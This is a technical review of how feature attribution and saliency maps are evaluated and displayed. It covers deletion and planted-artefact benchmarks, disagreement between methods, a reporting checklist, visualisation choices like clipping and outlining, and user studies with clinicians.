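In the photograph of two birds, the top two regions are the two heads in one map and make up the left bird in the other. Removing both heads lowers the score from 1 to 0, while removing the left bird has no effect, so the first map does better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only the heads also lowers the score to 0, while keeping only the left bird leaves it at 1, so the second map does better on sufficiency.

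Infidelity differs from both because it uses the sizes of the scores. Suppose two features contribute 3 and 1 to the output of a linear model, and a map gives them scores of 6 and 2. The ranking is right, so a deletion test does not detect the error. Infidelity compares the first feature's score of 6 with the actual drop of 3 in the output when that feature is removed, which gives a squared error of 9.

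Shanklin and colleagues distinguish such differences from measurement errors. A fill colour that makes the network misread an image causes an error that researchers can reduce, as ROAD tries to do. But a better filler would not settle whether the two heads or the left bird is the right explanation, because the two maps describe different facts about the same network. The choice between them depends on what the explanation is for. A sufficiency test shows a developer whether the network could recognise a bird from one part of the photograph, while a comprehensiveness test shows which parts the network needs.

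### When attribution methods disagree

The attribution methods disagree with each other as much as the measures do. The comparison mentioned earlier covered four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5, and Krishna and colleagues (2022) called this the disagreement problem. The rankings A, B, C, D, E and C, B, A, E, D have a correlation of exactly 0.5, but a user would start by investigating A under the first ranking and C under the second.

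Sarpong and Commey think much of this disagreement is harmless, because methods such as the gradient and Shapley values were never computing the same thing. Before reporting that two methods disagree, they suggest checking three things:

1. Do both methods explain the same output, such as the same label's score, and use the same features, such as pixels or regions?
2. Do they use the same baseline and the same meaning of "absent"?
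3. Does either score change when the software uses more steps or samples?

Only a difference that survives all three checks counts, in their view, as a substantive disagreement.

The checks are sensible, and the third can reveal a computing error. But if two methods pass them and still disagree, that doesn't mean one is wrong. In the earlier min example, IG and the Shapley value differ even though they use the same output, features and baseline and both calculations are exact.

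The survey also says elsewhere that disagreement is informative only between methods that share a value function, baseline, path and distribution of altered inputs. Methods that share all of these have few remaining ways to differ, so this stricter condition could be used to dismiss almost any conflict. It also doesn't help a user who has two maps but doesn't know which question each one answers, since that information has to come from whoever made the maps.

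### A checklist for reports

To supply it, Sarpong and Commey propose that any study using attributions should report ten things:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model, how it was trained, and the exact output explained |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any clipping, smoothing, colouring or removal of signs before display |
| 3 | The baseline or set of baselines |
| 4 | What it means for a feature to be absent or altered |
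| 5 | The path, or the way of sampling combinations of features |
| 6 | The axioms that the method does and does not satisfy |
| 7 | The number of steps or samples, the random seeds and the remaining error |
| 8 | The result of at least one randomisation test |
| 9 | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
| 10 | The known failures that are likely in this setting |

The first two items are fairly easy to fill in for an image classifier, which gives one score per label. They are harder for a large language model because it produces a sequence of words. The output explained could be the probability of the next word, of the whole answer, or of the answer being correct. The features could be fragments of words, sentences or entire documents in the prompt, and the same prompt can lead to different answers. Sarpong and Commey regard attribution for these models as largely an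 open problem, partly because methods like IG need many passes through a very large network. For smaller text classifiers, the usual tests are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which delete words instead of pixels.

Item 9 is the weakest part of the list because it lets researchers choose the measure, and that choice can decide the result. In Rong and colleagues' experiment, changing the filler moved one method from last place to first. A team could run several tests, report only the most favourable result and still satisfy the checklist. Elsewhere in the survey, Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different measures and reporting where they conflict, which would be a better requirement.

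Shanklin and colleagues would add that the choice needs to be justified. They examine the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to list the principal reasons. One bank has proposed choosing a fixed number of reasons by their average Shapley-style contribution. The rules for the notices and their purpose support some of the choices built into that procedure, but Shanklin and colleagues find that neither these nor the formula's mathematical properties justify the others.

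## Experiments where the right answer is known in advance

Deletion tests damage the image to find out what a network uses, but the damage itself can change the prediction. Researchers can avoid this by building the data so that a network can only succeed by using a certain feature, or by wiring the network so that part of the image can't affect the output. They then know what the map should or shouldn't highlight before they compute it. For example, if the network must use a watermark but the map highlights a bird, the saliency method is at fault.

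A network may rely on an object's surroundings, such as the leaf beside a cabbage butterfly, so a box drawn around the object doesn't establish which pixels a saliency map should highlight.

### Cutting parts of the image off from the output

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, start from the grid pointing game, a test that arranges four photographs with different labels in a 2 × 2 grid, computes a map for one label and measures the share of the positive scores that falls on the matching photograph. A perfect share is 1, and a map that spreads its scores evenly gets 0.25. But the network takes the whole grid as input. In one grid with two kinds of dog, the network's score for one dog depended partly on the other because they share simple visual features, so a map that highlighted both dogs could have been right.

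Their own test, DiFull, removes this doubt by passing each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and giving each one its own final classifier. The score for the top-left photograph therefore depends only on that photograph. DiFull cuts connections inside the network and leaves the pixels alone, so no hole in the image can affect the score. The top-left and bottom-right photographs share a label, so a method that highlights everything typical of that label will wrongly highlight the bottom-right photograph when explaining the top-left score.

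The researchers computed 2,000 maps per method on two ImageNet classifiers. Gradient times input, IG and Guided Backpropagation put nearly all their positive scores in the correct photograph. This result was almost guaranteed, since the gradient is exactly zero wherever the input has no connection to the output.

Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs with the shared label. Suppose one of the network's activation grids responds to butterfly wings, with a value of 8 at each of the two butterflies and 0 at the other two photographs. The score for the top-left butterfly has a gradient of 1 at its own position and 0 at the other three. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to 1/4 and multiplies the whole grid by it, which gives 2 at both butterflies, so half the credit goes to a photograph that cannot affect the score. Layer-CAM, a variant that skips the averaging, avoids this error.

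RISE also did poorly, because a disconnected pixel can get credit when it is hidden or shown at the same time as a connected one. With 1,000 random masks, its maps located the correct photograph well in only about half the cases.

DiFull can prove that a score is wrong but not that it is right because, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, they have no known answer within the correct photograph. Even a near-perfect result therefore leaves much untested. Guided Backpropagation achieved one, yet its maps barely changed when other researchers scrambled a network's upper layers.

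### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the part of the network after that layer. IG normally explains the whole network, starting from the pixels, which is harder. To compare them fairly, Rao and colleagues choose a layer, treat everything before it as preprocessing and compute every method's scores for the activations at that layer.

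Before this correction, Grad-CAM scores far higher than the other methods in the grid pointing game. IG and gradient times input, applied to the pixels, place positive scores outside the correct photograph almost as often as inside it. After the correction, both locate the photograph about as well as Grad-CAM at the last layer, while Grad-CAM does very badly at early layers. The extended study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found the same pattern in seven networks. LRP did well at every depth, but only with suitable settings. The best-performing settings favour positive contributions, and the test counts only positive scores.

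So Grad-CAM's lead came largely from the layer where people apply it. A unit in a late layer can respond to a wide area of the photograph, so a bright cell is weak evidence that the pixels directly beneath it mattered. Grad-CAM's lead therefore doesn't make late-layer maps the better choice for questions about pixels.

Blurring IG's pixel map also closed the gap. With a wide enough blur, IG at the input beat Grad-CAM at the last layer on VGG networks. In retraining tests, blurring improved results without adding any information about the network. Here the gain is better justified, because blurring lets noise cancel before the test discards the negative scores. Suppose two neighbouring pixels in the correct photograph score +6 and −4, and two in another photograph score +5 and −5. Counting only positive scores, the correct photograph gets 6/11, or 55%. If each pair is averaged first, the scores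 become +1 and 0, and the correct photograph gets 100%. Blurring did not help gradient times input on networks with batch normalisation.

### Forcing a network to use an artefact

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) controlled what a network must use to be accurate, whereas DiFull controls what it cannot use. They took photographs of two bird species and reassigned the labels by coin toss, so that nothing about the birds predicted the label. Then they altered every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark. A network that ignores the alteration can only guess. The chance of guessing at least 95% of 200 test images correctly is below one in 10⁴³, so a network that accurate must be using the alteration.

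Researchers trained 100 networks using five kinds of image alteration: watermarks, blurring, pixel noise, and changes of brightness or hue. About 70 networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, the researchers measured the share of total attribution, ignoring signs, that fell in the area the alteration could affect. They used the same area for unaltered images, because a network can legitimately base a negative answer on the absence of a watermark.

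The share should have been close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the area covered 40% of the image, so a random map would have scored 40%. The gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME did worse, and no method was reliable across all the alterations. The maps were often better at showing that a watermark was present than at showing that its absence had decided the prediction. Making an alteration easier to see consistently raised the share only for SHAP with watermarks, although people most need help with artefacts they can't easily see.

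Faint noise across the rest of the image can lower this measure considerably. Suppose a watermark covers 2% of an image and its pixels score 50 times as high as the rest on average. A viewer would see the watermark clearly, but its share of the total score would be only about half. A low share therefore doesn't always mean that a viewer would miss the artefact.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a version in which the bird still helped predict the label. They kept each original label with probability r, so a network could use both the bird and the alteration. Shapley's axioms, applied to the accuracy of a near-perfect network, give the altered area at least 1.5 − r of the credit, which is 70% when r is 0.8. For watermarks, the share of credit SHAP gave this area fell as r rose, as expected, but this didn't happen for the other alterations. This is weaker evidence than the coin-toss experiment,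 because dividing credit for a network's accuracy is a different task from dividing credit for one prediction.

### Birds assembled from parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) designed *FunnyBirds* to measure how much each feature mattered as well as where it was. They rendered 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To remove a beak, they render the bird again without one. Half the training images had parts removed at random, so a beakless bird is not off-distribution. If a bird with missing parts could belong to several species, the training labels treat them all as equally valid.

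Six tests contribute to three scores. Four check whether the map highlights the parts that identify the species and leaves out those that don't matter. The fifth ranks the parts by their scores in the map and compares this with their ranking by how much the output drops when each is removed. The sixth uses maps for two other species and checks whether each map gives higher scores to the parts that species shares with the bird.

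The table gives the average of the three scores and, in brackets, the score for ordering the parts. An ordering score of 0.5 means no correlation with the measured drops.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.85 (0.67) | 0.81 (0.59) | 0.82 (0.65) |
| IG without signs | 0.83 (0.69) | 0.75 (0.53) | 0.76 (0.63) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 (0.75) | 0.69 (0.55) | 0.66 (0.70) |
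| RISE | 0.78 (0.73) | 0.62 (0.56) | 0.77 (0.79) |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 (0.55) | 0.64 (0.54) | 0.57 (0.51) |

IG did best on average among the methods that work on any network. Retraining changed the average by as much as 0.039, which could account for Grad-CAM's narrow lead on VGG16 but not for its drop on the other two networks. Discarding the signs of IG's attributions made it worse at telling species apart. An LRP variant designed for transformers scored 0.86 on the vision transformer.

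All 24 combinations of network and method were weak at ordering the parts. The highest score was RISE's 0.79, which corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.58. Some of this weakness may come from the test. Hesse and colleagues remove one part at a time, as if the network used each part separately, and they acknowledge that real networks may not. If a beak and a tail each identify a species, removing either one alone may change the output very little, as in the saturated two-input network.

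### Faults that nobody suspects

Developers often want maps in order to find faults. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of fault and compared maps from up to 15 methods:

| Planted fault | What the maps showed |
|---|---|
| All birds against sky, all dogs against bamboo | Most methods highlighted the background |
| 10% of training labels wrong | Maps for mislabelled images looked much as they did with correct labels (similarity 0.73 to 0.99) |
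| Some weights reset to random values | Guided Backpropagation and several related methods hardly changed |
| Images of a kind the network was not trained on | Maps often looked like those from a suitable network, though the pixel rankings differed |

The network trained with wrong labels still classified 88% of test images correctly, so it probably still based its predictions on the animals. A correct map would then change little, so the result for wrong labels doesn't necessarily mean that the maps failed.

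The success with backgrounds is also less certain than it looks. The network was 97% accurate on backgrounds alone, which shows that it could use them but not that it ignored the animals. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it also did well on the animals alone. A map that attributed the prediction to both the animal and the background might therefore have been correct but still scored lower.

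Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested more directly whether each network relied on a spurious signal. They added a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the training images of one class. After training, they added the same signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the signal, they counted the network as relying on it. They also trained networks for which fewer than 10% switched.

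The next table uses SSIM to show how closely the maps of tagged images matched a picture in which only the tag is highlighted. That picture is the right answer only for a network that relies on the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
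| IG | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

A high match with the tag-only picture is poor evidence that the network relies on the tag. Guided Backpropagation did best when the network used the tag, but it also gave the most convincing false alarms when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, the gradient matched the tag-only picture better when the network ignored the tag than when it used it. Some of the similarity may come from SSIM itself, because a tag-only picture is blank almost everywhere and agreement on blank areas raises the score.

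All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. A heatmap can show that the background matters, but not whether the network responds to the scenery or the blur.

A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. To imitate this, the researchers took untagged images and compared the maps from a network that relied on the tag with those from a network that didn't. On hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods. They concluded that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown signal. In their user study, people who had not been warned about the signal did not reliably reject the faulty networks.

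On the researchers' scale, values below 0.4 mean weak similarity, so three of the methods produced different maps for the two networks. But a developer usually has only one network and nothing to compare it with. Even a perfect map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so the failure is partly due to the choice of images, which a better attribution method would not fix. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown signals.

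### Planted words in language models

Researchers can easily plant a rule in text by inventing words that appear nowhere else in the data. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted such words into film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one invented word determined the label; in another, the order of two words did. Networks trained on the altered texts were almost 100% accurate on texts where only the planted rule gave the label, while networks trained on the original texts scored 50%.

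They tested BERT, a transformer, and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time. The table shows how often the highest-ranked words were the planted ones in short film reviews:

| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
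| IG, unknown-word or mask baseline | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

Details of the calculation mattered as much as the choice of method. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list. Scoring words by the Euclidean norm of this gradient gave 0.99 for single words on BERT, but averaging its entries gave only about 0.4 because positive and negative entries cancel. For example, a gradient of (3, −3) has an average of 0 and a norm of about 4.2. For IG, replacing the mask baseline with a padding symbol cut the result for ordered pairs on BERT from 0.71 to 0.14.

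The methods rank differently on text models than on image classifiers. IG led the general-purpose methods on FunnyBirds, including on its vision transformer, but on BERT it trailed both LIME and the size of the gradient. That comparison is indirect, since the tests differ and FunnyBirds didn't include the plain gradient. The LSTM and BERT results are better evidence that the ranking depends on the model, because both were tested with the same texts and planted words. Gradient times input went from first place for ordered pairs on the LSTM to last on BERT.

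More recently, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, scored internal features of the small language model GPT-2. They extracted these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into parts that are easier to interpret. They then checked, on pairs of sentences that differed only by a known edit, whether the scores identified the change in sentiment. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the result was 0.792 for inserted sentiment and 0.520 for deleted sentiment.

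Image saliency maps had similar trouble with missing watermarks. This is probably because several common methods give no credit to a feature that is switched off, even if its absence decided the output. Similarly, IG with a black baseline gives no credit to a black pixel.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* uses grammar as the known answer. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the plural "keys" determines the verb, so a map for "are" should highlight "keys". The model may have found another cue, however, so this test is more like checking a map against a box around an object than against a planted word.

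Generated text adds another difficulty, because a model's later words depend on its own earlier ones. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) warns against treating scores for words the model has already written as explanations of the prompt's influence. Suppose a planted word in the prompt determines the first word of an answer, and that first word determines the second. A map for the second word might correctly show a high score for the first word and almost none for the planted word. The paper concludes that no single standard is enough to judge attribution for these models, because the test has to match the question.

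### Simple plants and real features

Planting the right answer in advance can show whether a bad map comes from the method or the model, which a map of an ordinary photograph cannot show. The certainty of the answer depends on the experiment's design. DiFull guarantees that some regions have no effect, and random labels make it practically certain that an accurate network uses the planted artefact. Removing one bird part at a time only approximates the right answer. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, needs to know only relative importance, and compares pairs of models or inputs in which a feature should matter more in one than in the other.

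The main weakness is that planted features are usually simple. In the text experiments, gradient times input found every planted word in the LSTM, but its score fell to 0.35 on long film reviews when the planted word counted only if a companion word was also present. Because one extra condition made such a difference, success with a watermark is weak evidence of how a method will perform on a network that combines hundreds of weak cues.

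Failing such a test is more informative than passing it, because a method that misses an obvious artefact is unlikely to be reliable for subtle ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before analysing the real model, developers do a dry run in which they train a model that must use a known feature and check that their method finds it. The planted feature should resemble the fault they are worried about. For example, one network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner, a cue that may be spread across the whole image. A dry run with a small tag in the corner would not show whether a saliency map could reveal such a cue.

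## How attribution numbers are turned into a picture

Even if an attribution is correct, the viewer sees only a picture of it. The attribution for a colour photograph of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has about three million scores, one for each red, green and blue value, which software must reduce to one visible colour per pixel. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* that a simple way of doing this can hide most of the attribution.

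### From scores to colours

Software usually starts by combining each pixel's three colour scores into one number. Suppose one pixel scores +5, −4 and +1, and another scores +3 for every colour. Adding the scores gives 2 and 9, adding their absolute values gives 10 and 9, and taking the largest absolute value gives 5 and 3. The second pixel looks more important only with the signed sum, which is also the only one of the three methods that preserves completeness.

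*SmoothGrad* found that dropping the signs of gradients made clearer pictures for ImageNet photographs. It suggests that a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, although both are evidence of a ball. This is a good reason to drop the sign of a gradient, which shows only whether brightening a pixel would raise the prediction. It is a weaker reason to drop the sign in IG, where a negative score means that the pixel lowered the prediction relative to the baseline, because evidence against a label then looks like evidence for it. Missing signs were also part of the 2018 dispute over randomisation tests.

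The treatment of negative scores can decide the result of a study. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) used attributions from four versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to predict where people look. The raw scores showed no effect. Discarding negative scores produced an effect in all four models, shifting the scores so the lowest became zero did so in three, and applying a softmax did so in two. The paper concludes that negative scores are unreliable or uninformative for this task. That is possible, but favouring whichever of four treatments gave the most positive results is weak evidence for it.

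The next step is to set the scale. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) describes a typical recipe, which drops the signs of the scores, adds them up across the colour channels, caps the totals at the 99th percentile and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. If the software rescales each image separately, as in the 2018 randomisation tests, the picture no longer shows how large the scores were. Unofficial Google Data Science notes this effect in its pictures of the fireboat's gradients at different brightness levels, the last few of which would have looked nearly black on a shared scale.

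A shared scale can also expose errors. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) examined maps made by hiding random parts of an image. On a shared scale, the maps dimmed as the most important features became harder to recognise. This suggested that some other parts had scored highly only because they were often visible alongside those features. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) sets its scale using percentiles from a whole collection of maps.

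Using the same scale for several images works only if their scores are comparable. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) warns that scores from XRAI, the region-based method, are not comparable between images. IG scores for the same network, output and baseline have a common unit, because completeness means they add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline.

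Many pipelines also smooth the map, and the order of the steps matters. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) drops the signs first, then blurs the map, scales it to its 99th percentile and removes low values. In the earlier grid example, a pair of pixels scoring +6 and −4 averaged 1, while a pair scoring +5 and −5 averaged 0. If the software drops the signs first, both pairs average 5. This order suited the neuroimaging study because its known answers marked where a signal was but not its direction.

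### Four principles and a fireboat

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed four principles for these choices:

- **Graphical integrity:** the picture should match the proportions of the scores, so a feature with twice the attribution should look twice as bright. Positive and negative scores should look different.
- **Coverage:** a large share of the important features should be visible.
- **Morphological clarity:** the highlighted features should have clear shapes, without visual noise.
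- **Layer separation:** the viewer should be able to see both the attributions and the original image.

Coverage was new, and the other three were already standard in visualisation or computer vision. Exact graphical integrity is hard to achieve because perceived brightness is not proportional to the values sent to a screen.

They demonstrated the need for coverage on the fireboat photograph, using IG with a black baseline. They showed only positive scores, scaled linearly so that the highest had a brightness of 255, the maximum on an ordinary screen. This naive visualisation, as they call it, highlighted the water jets on the left but not those on the right or the structure of the boat. It looked much like a picture of only the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which held 7.7% of the total attribution.

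A few pixels have very high attribution scores, but most of the total attribution is spread across a huge number of low-scoring pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues found this pattern in 63 images with integrated gradients, gradient times input and Guided Backpropagation. Showing 80% of the attribution would require about 150,000 of an image's million pixels.

Suppose we want 75% of the fireboat's positive attribution to be visible. We rank the pixels from highest to lowest score and add up the scores until they reach 75% of the total. The top pixel scores about 25 times as high as the last one we need. If brightness is proportional to score and the top pixel gets 255, that last pixel gets about 255/25 ≈ 10, which looks black.

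Clipping fixes this by treating every score above a chosen limit as equal to the limit. With the limit at the 99th percentile, the ratio falls from 25 to 5, and the last pixel's brightness rises to 255/5 ≈ 50, which is visible. But the limit is only a fifth of the highest score, so two pixels can look identical when one scores five times as high as the other. The top 1% of pixels, about 10,000 in a million, all look equally bright, so a reader looking for the strongest evidence can't pick it out among them.

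Coverage is only a rough measure of what a viewer misses. It counts pixels, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge, while people look for features such as boats and water jets. A few bright pixels may be enough to show a whole jet. If some of the low scores are noise, clipping makes that noise visible too.

They distinguish two cases of negative scores. Some negative pixels lie beside positive ones along an edge, probably because the network is detecting the edge, and showing them adds clutter. In other images a whole feature is negative and counts against the label, so a viewer should see it. They recommend showing both signs at first and hiding the negative scores if these are mostly redundant, as they were for the fireboat. This risks hiding a feature that counts against the label in a later image. *GeoXplain*, the weather-forecasting tool, avoids this by detecting signed scores and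 giving them a two-sided colour scale centred on zero.

Labels can prevent some misunderstandings. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest printing the class name, the prediction score and whether the picture distinguishes positive from negative attributions. One of their examples also lists the display settings. This seems worth doing every time, because viewers can't otherwise tell how much clipping has changed the picture. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, a participant who saw Grad-CAM and LIME pictures asked for a scale.

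### Closing, opening and outlining

Sundararajan and colleagues used two standard operations, closing and opening, to make shapes clearer. Closing expands each highlighted area and then shrinks it by the same amount, which fills small holes. Opening shrinks each area first and then expands it, which removes small specks. The table shows their effect on a row of pixels, where 1 means highlighted and each expansion or shrinkage moves a boundary by one pixel.

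| Stage | Row of pixels |
|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 |
| After closing | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 |
| After closing and opening | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 |

Closing can highlight pixels that were not highlighted in the original map, and opening can delete pixels that were. A deleted speck may be noise in a photograph of a dog, but in a retinal photograph it could be a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that is a sign of diabetic eye disease. A network might also rely on a texture that looks like noise, so Sundararajan and colleagues suggest giving these operations their own control.

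To outline regions, the software marks every pixel with a non-zero score, groups the pixels that touch, ranks the groups by total score and draws borders around the top few. This works only if an earlier step has set low scores to zero, because otherwise nearly the whole image could form one group. Ranking by total also favours large, faint areas, so 400 pixels that score 1 each outrank 20 that score 10 each. The viewer also can't see which parts of an outlined region scored highest.

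Outlines leave the photograph visible. A heatmap laid over a grey copy of the image avoids a clash of colours but still hides detail. Using the map to dim the photograph, as the 2017 fireboat pictures did, counts brightness twice if the map comes from IG with a black baseline. IG already multiplies the average gradient by the pixel's brightness, and dimming multiplies by it again. If two pixels have the same average gradient but one is half as bright, the darker one gets half the score and a quarter of the brightness in the picture.

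The dermatologists consulted for *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* also said that rainbow heatmaps hid the lesion, and they found it tedious to switch between the two images. But many of the 11 radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) wanted to control when the AI's output appeared, for example by switching the heatmap on and off, so that they could form their own view first. They also wanted each highlighted area labelled with the finding, without cluttering the screen.

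People may start to ignore a cluttered map because it is hard to read. But Sundararajan and colleagues also warn that adjusting a map until it agrees with the user encourages confirmation bias. Tidying can improve the look of an unfaithful map as easily as a faithful one. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied closing and opening to Guided Backpropagation maps, these also became less cluttered, although the method had produced nearly the same X-ray map for a trained network and a random one.

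### Which pictures ophthalmologists preferred

Sundararajan and colleagues tested their displays with five ophthalmologists, two for each retinal photograph. Each doctor first graded the photograph for diabetic eye disease, then saw two displays of the same IG scores side by side and chose the one that better supported their assessment.

The first comparison covered 87 images. The clipped version showed all scores above the 95th percentile at the same brightness and set those below the 30th to zero. The doctors preferred the naive version by about 2 to 1, the opposite of what the coverage principle suggests. The naive version more often missed important features, while the clipped version more often highlighted irrelevant ones. Once a display showed the essential features, the doctors didn't find extra coverage helpful.

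The researchers concluded that they had probably clipped too aggressively. Their settings gave full brightness to 5% of the pixels, compared with 1% in the fireboat picture. They suggested letting users adjust the coverage with a slider. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test milder clipping on the retinal photographs. The retinal photograph they chose to illustrate clipping was unusual because both doctors who assessed it preferred the clipped version.

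In the second comparison, of 51 images, the doctors preferred outlines to the clipped version by about 2 to 1. Outlines missed features more often, probably because opening had removed small ones. The doctors cited missed features in 31 of the 36 assessments where they did not prefer the outlines. Outlining changed both clarity and coverage, so clarity alone may not explain the preference. The doctors had limited time, so nobody compared outlines with the naive version.

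The study used only five doctors, and its analysis treated every assessment as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. A bigger problem is that the study measured only preference. One clipped map highlighted a notch at the edge of a retinal photograph, which has nothing to do with the disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that some makes of camera were used more often for patients with certain grades of disease, and that the network learned to use the notch as a clue. A doctor might reject that map as irrelevant, although it could have revealed a serious fault in the network. High ratings don't establish better diagnoses either, as *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports in its review of clinical studies.

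Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023) measured performance as well as preference in *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*. Five trainee radiologists read 249 chest X-rays with three displays of the same AI output, waiting at least a month between rounds. They identified 68.2% of the abnormal X-rays with outlines, 70.3% with a heatmap and 71.5% with both. Only the difference between outlines and the combined display was statistically significant. The heatmap's colours showed the system's confidence in each finding, so the result may not carry over to saliency maps. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that the outlines the ophthalmologists liked would help them find more disease.

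### Contours, colours and sliders

Later studies with larger groups confirm that how a map is displayed affects how people judge it. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed Grad-CAM maps to 90 people as heatmaps, contour lines or masks that show or hide each pixel. Each person saw one type of display. In each trial, they saw nine versions of one map with different settings and selected those that captured the object in the photograph.

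When a map overlapped well with the object, people accepted more of the heatmaps and contours than of the masks, probably because they could discount the fainter areas. On average, they accepted 3.6 of the nine versions when the map extended well beyond the object, but only 2.4 when it covered too little of it. They preferred a high cut-off for maps that covered too much and a low one for maps that covered too little. A designer who adjusts the cut-off by eye can therefore make a poorly aligned map look well aligned, and even good alignment with the object measures a map's plausibility, not its faithfulness to the model.

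The choice of colours had less effect in an experiment with 455 people. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, tested two blue-to-red colour maps and Cividis, which was designed for people with colour vision deficiency. Task performance was comparable across groups, but participants with visual impairments were less confident, even with Cividis. However, average accuracy was 51%, about as good as guessing, with 70% of positive cases and 33% of negative ones identified correctly. An experiment in which people could hardly do the task provides little evidence about which colours would help in a task they could do. It is still sensible to avoid red and green for opposite signs, as in the fireboat pictures, because many colour-blind people can't easily tell them apart.

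In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) tried the kind of slider that Sundararajan and colleagues had suggested. Their 24 participants looked at mock-ups of heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation for a bird classifier. The heatmap slider grew or shrank a mask according to the importance of each area. Twelve participants said filtering made the explanations less overwhelming, but participants did not rate their understanding of the model significantly higher with the interactive versions than with the static ones. A slider also lets people stop at the setting that matches what they expected, so it would be safer to start everyone at the same setting and record any changes.

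### Scoring regions instead of pixels

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) builds the grouping into the attribution method. It computes IG with black and white baselines, then segments the photograph in six ways, from fine to coarse. It widens each segment by five pixels to include the edges around it. It then repeatedly adds to the map the segment with the highest average score over its pixels not yet in the map. The order in which segments are added ranks the regions.

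Averaging signed scores over a segment lets noise cancel, as blurring does. Suppose four pixels in one segment score +6, −5, +4 and −5, and every pixel in another scores +1. A pixel map highlights the +6 most strongly, but XRAI ranks the second segment higher because its average is 1 and the first segment's is 0. Averaging can also hide a small lesion. If 30 lesion pixels score 10 each in a 600-pixel segment whose other pixels score zero, the average is 0.5, so the lesion ranks below the segment that averages 1 unless a smaller segment isolates it.

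In a test that compared the maps with outlined objects in ImageNet photographs, XRAI scored 0.836, Grad-CAM 0.742 and IG with the same two baselines 0.729, where 1 is perfect. In a second test, Kapishnikov and colleagues started with a blurred photograph, sharpened the highest-ranked areas first and measured how quickly the network recovered its prediction. XRAI did best in three of the four comparisons, and Grad-CAM did slightly better in the other. IG did much worse in all four, although XRAI used the same kind of IG scores.

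Part of that gain may come from noise cancelling out to reveal real signal, but part may come from the edges in the photograph. The segments follow those edges, so XRAI can draw a neat border around a dog even if the network used only a patch of fur. Kapishnikov and colleagues point out that the algorithm does not explicitly favour regions that people find meaningful. But people tend to see objects as areas with edges around them, so the segmentation makes such regions likely.

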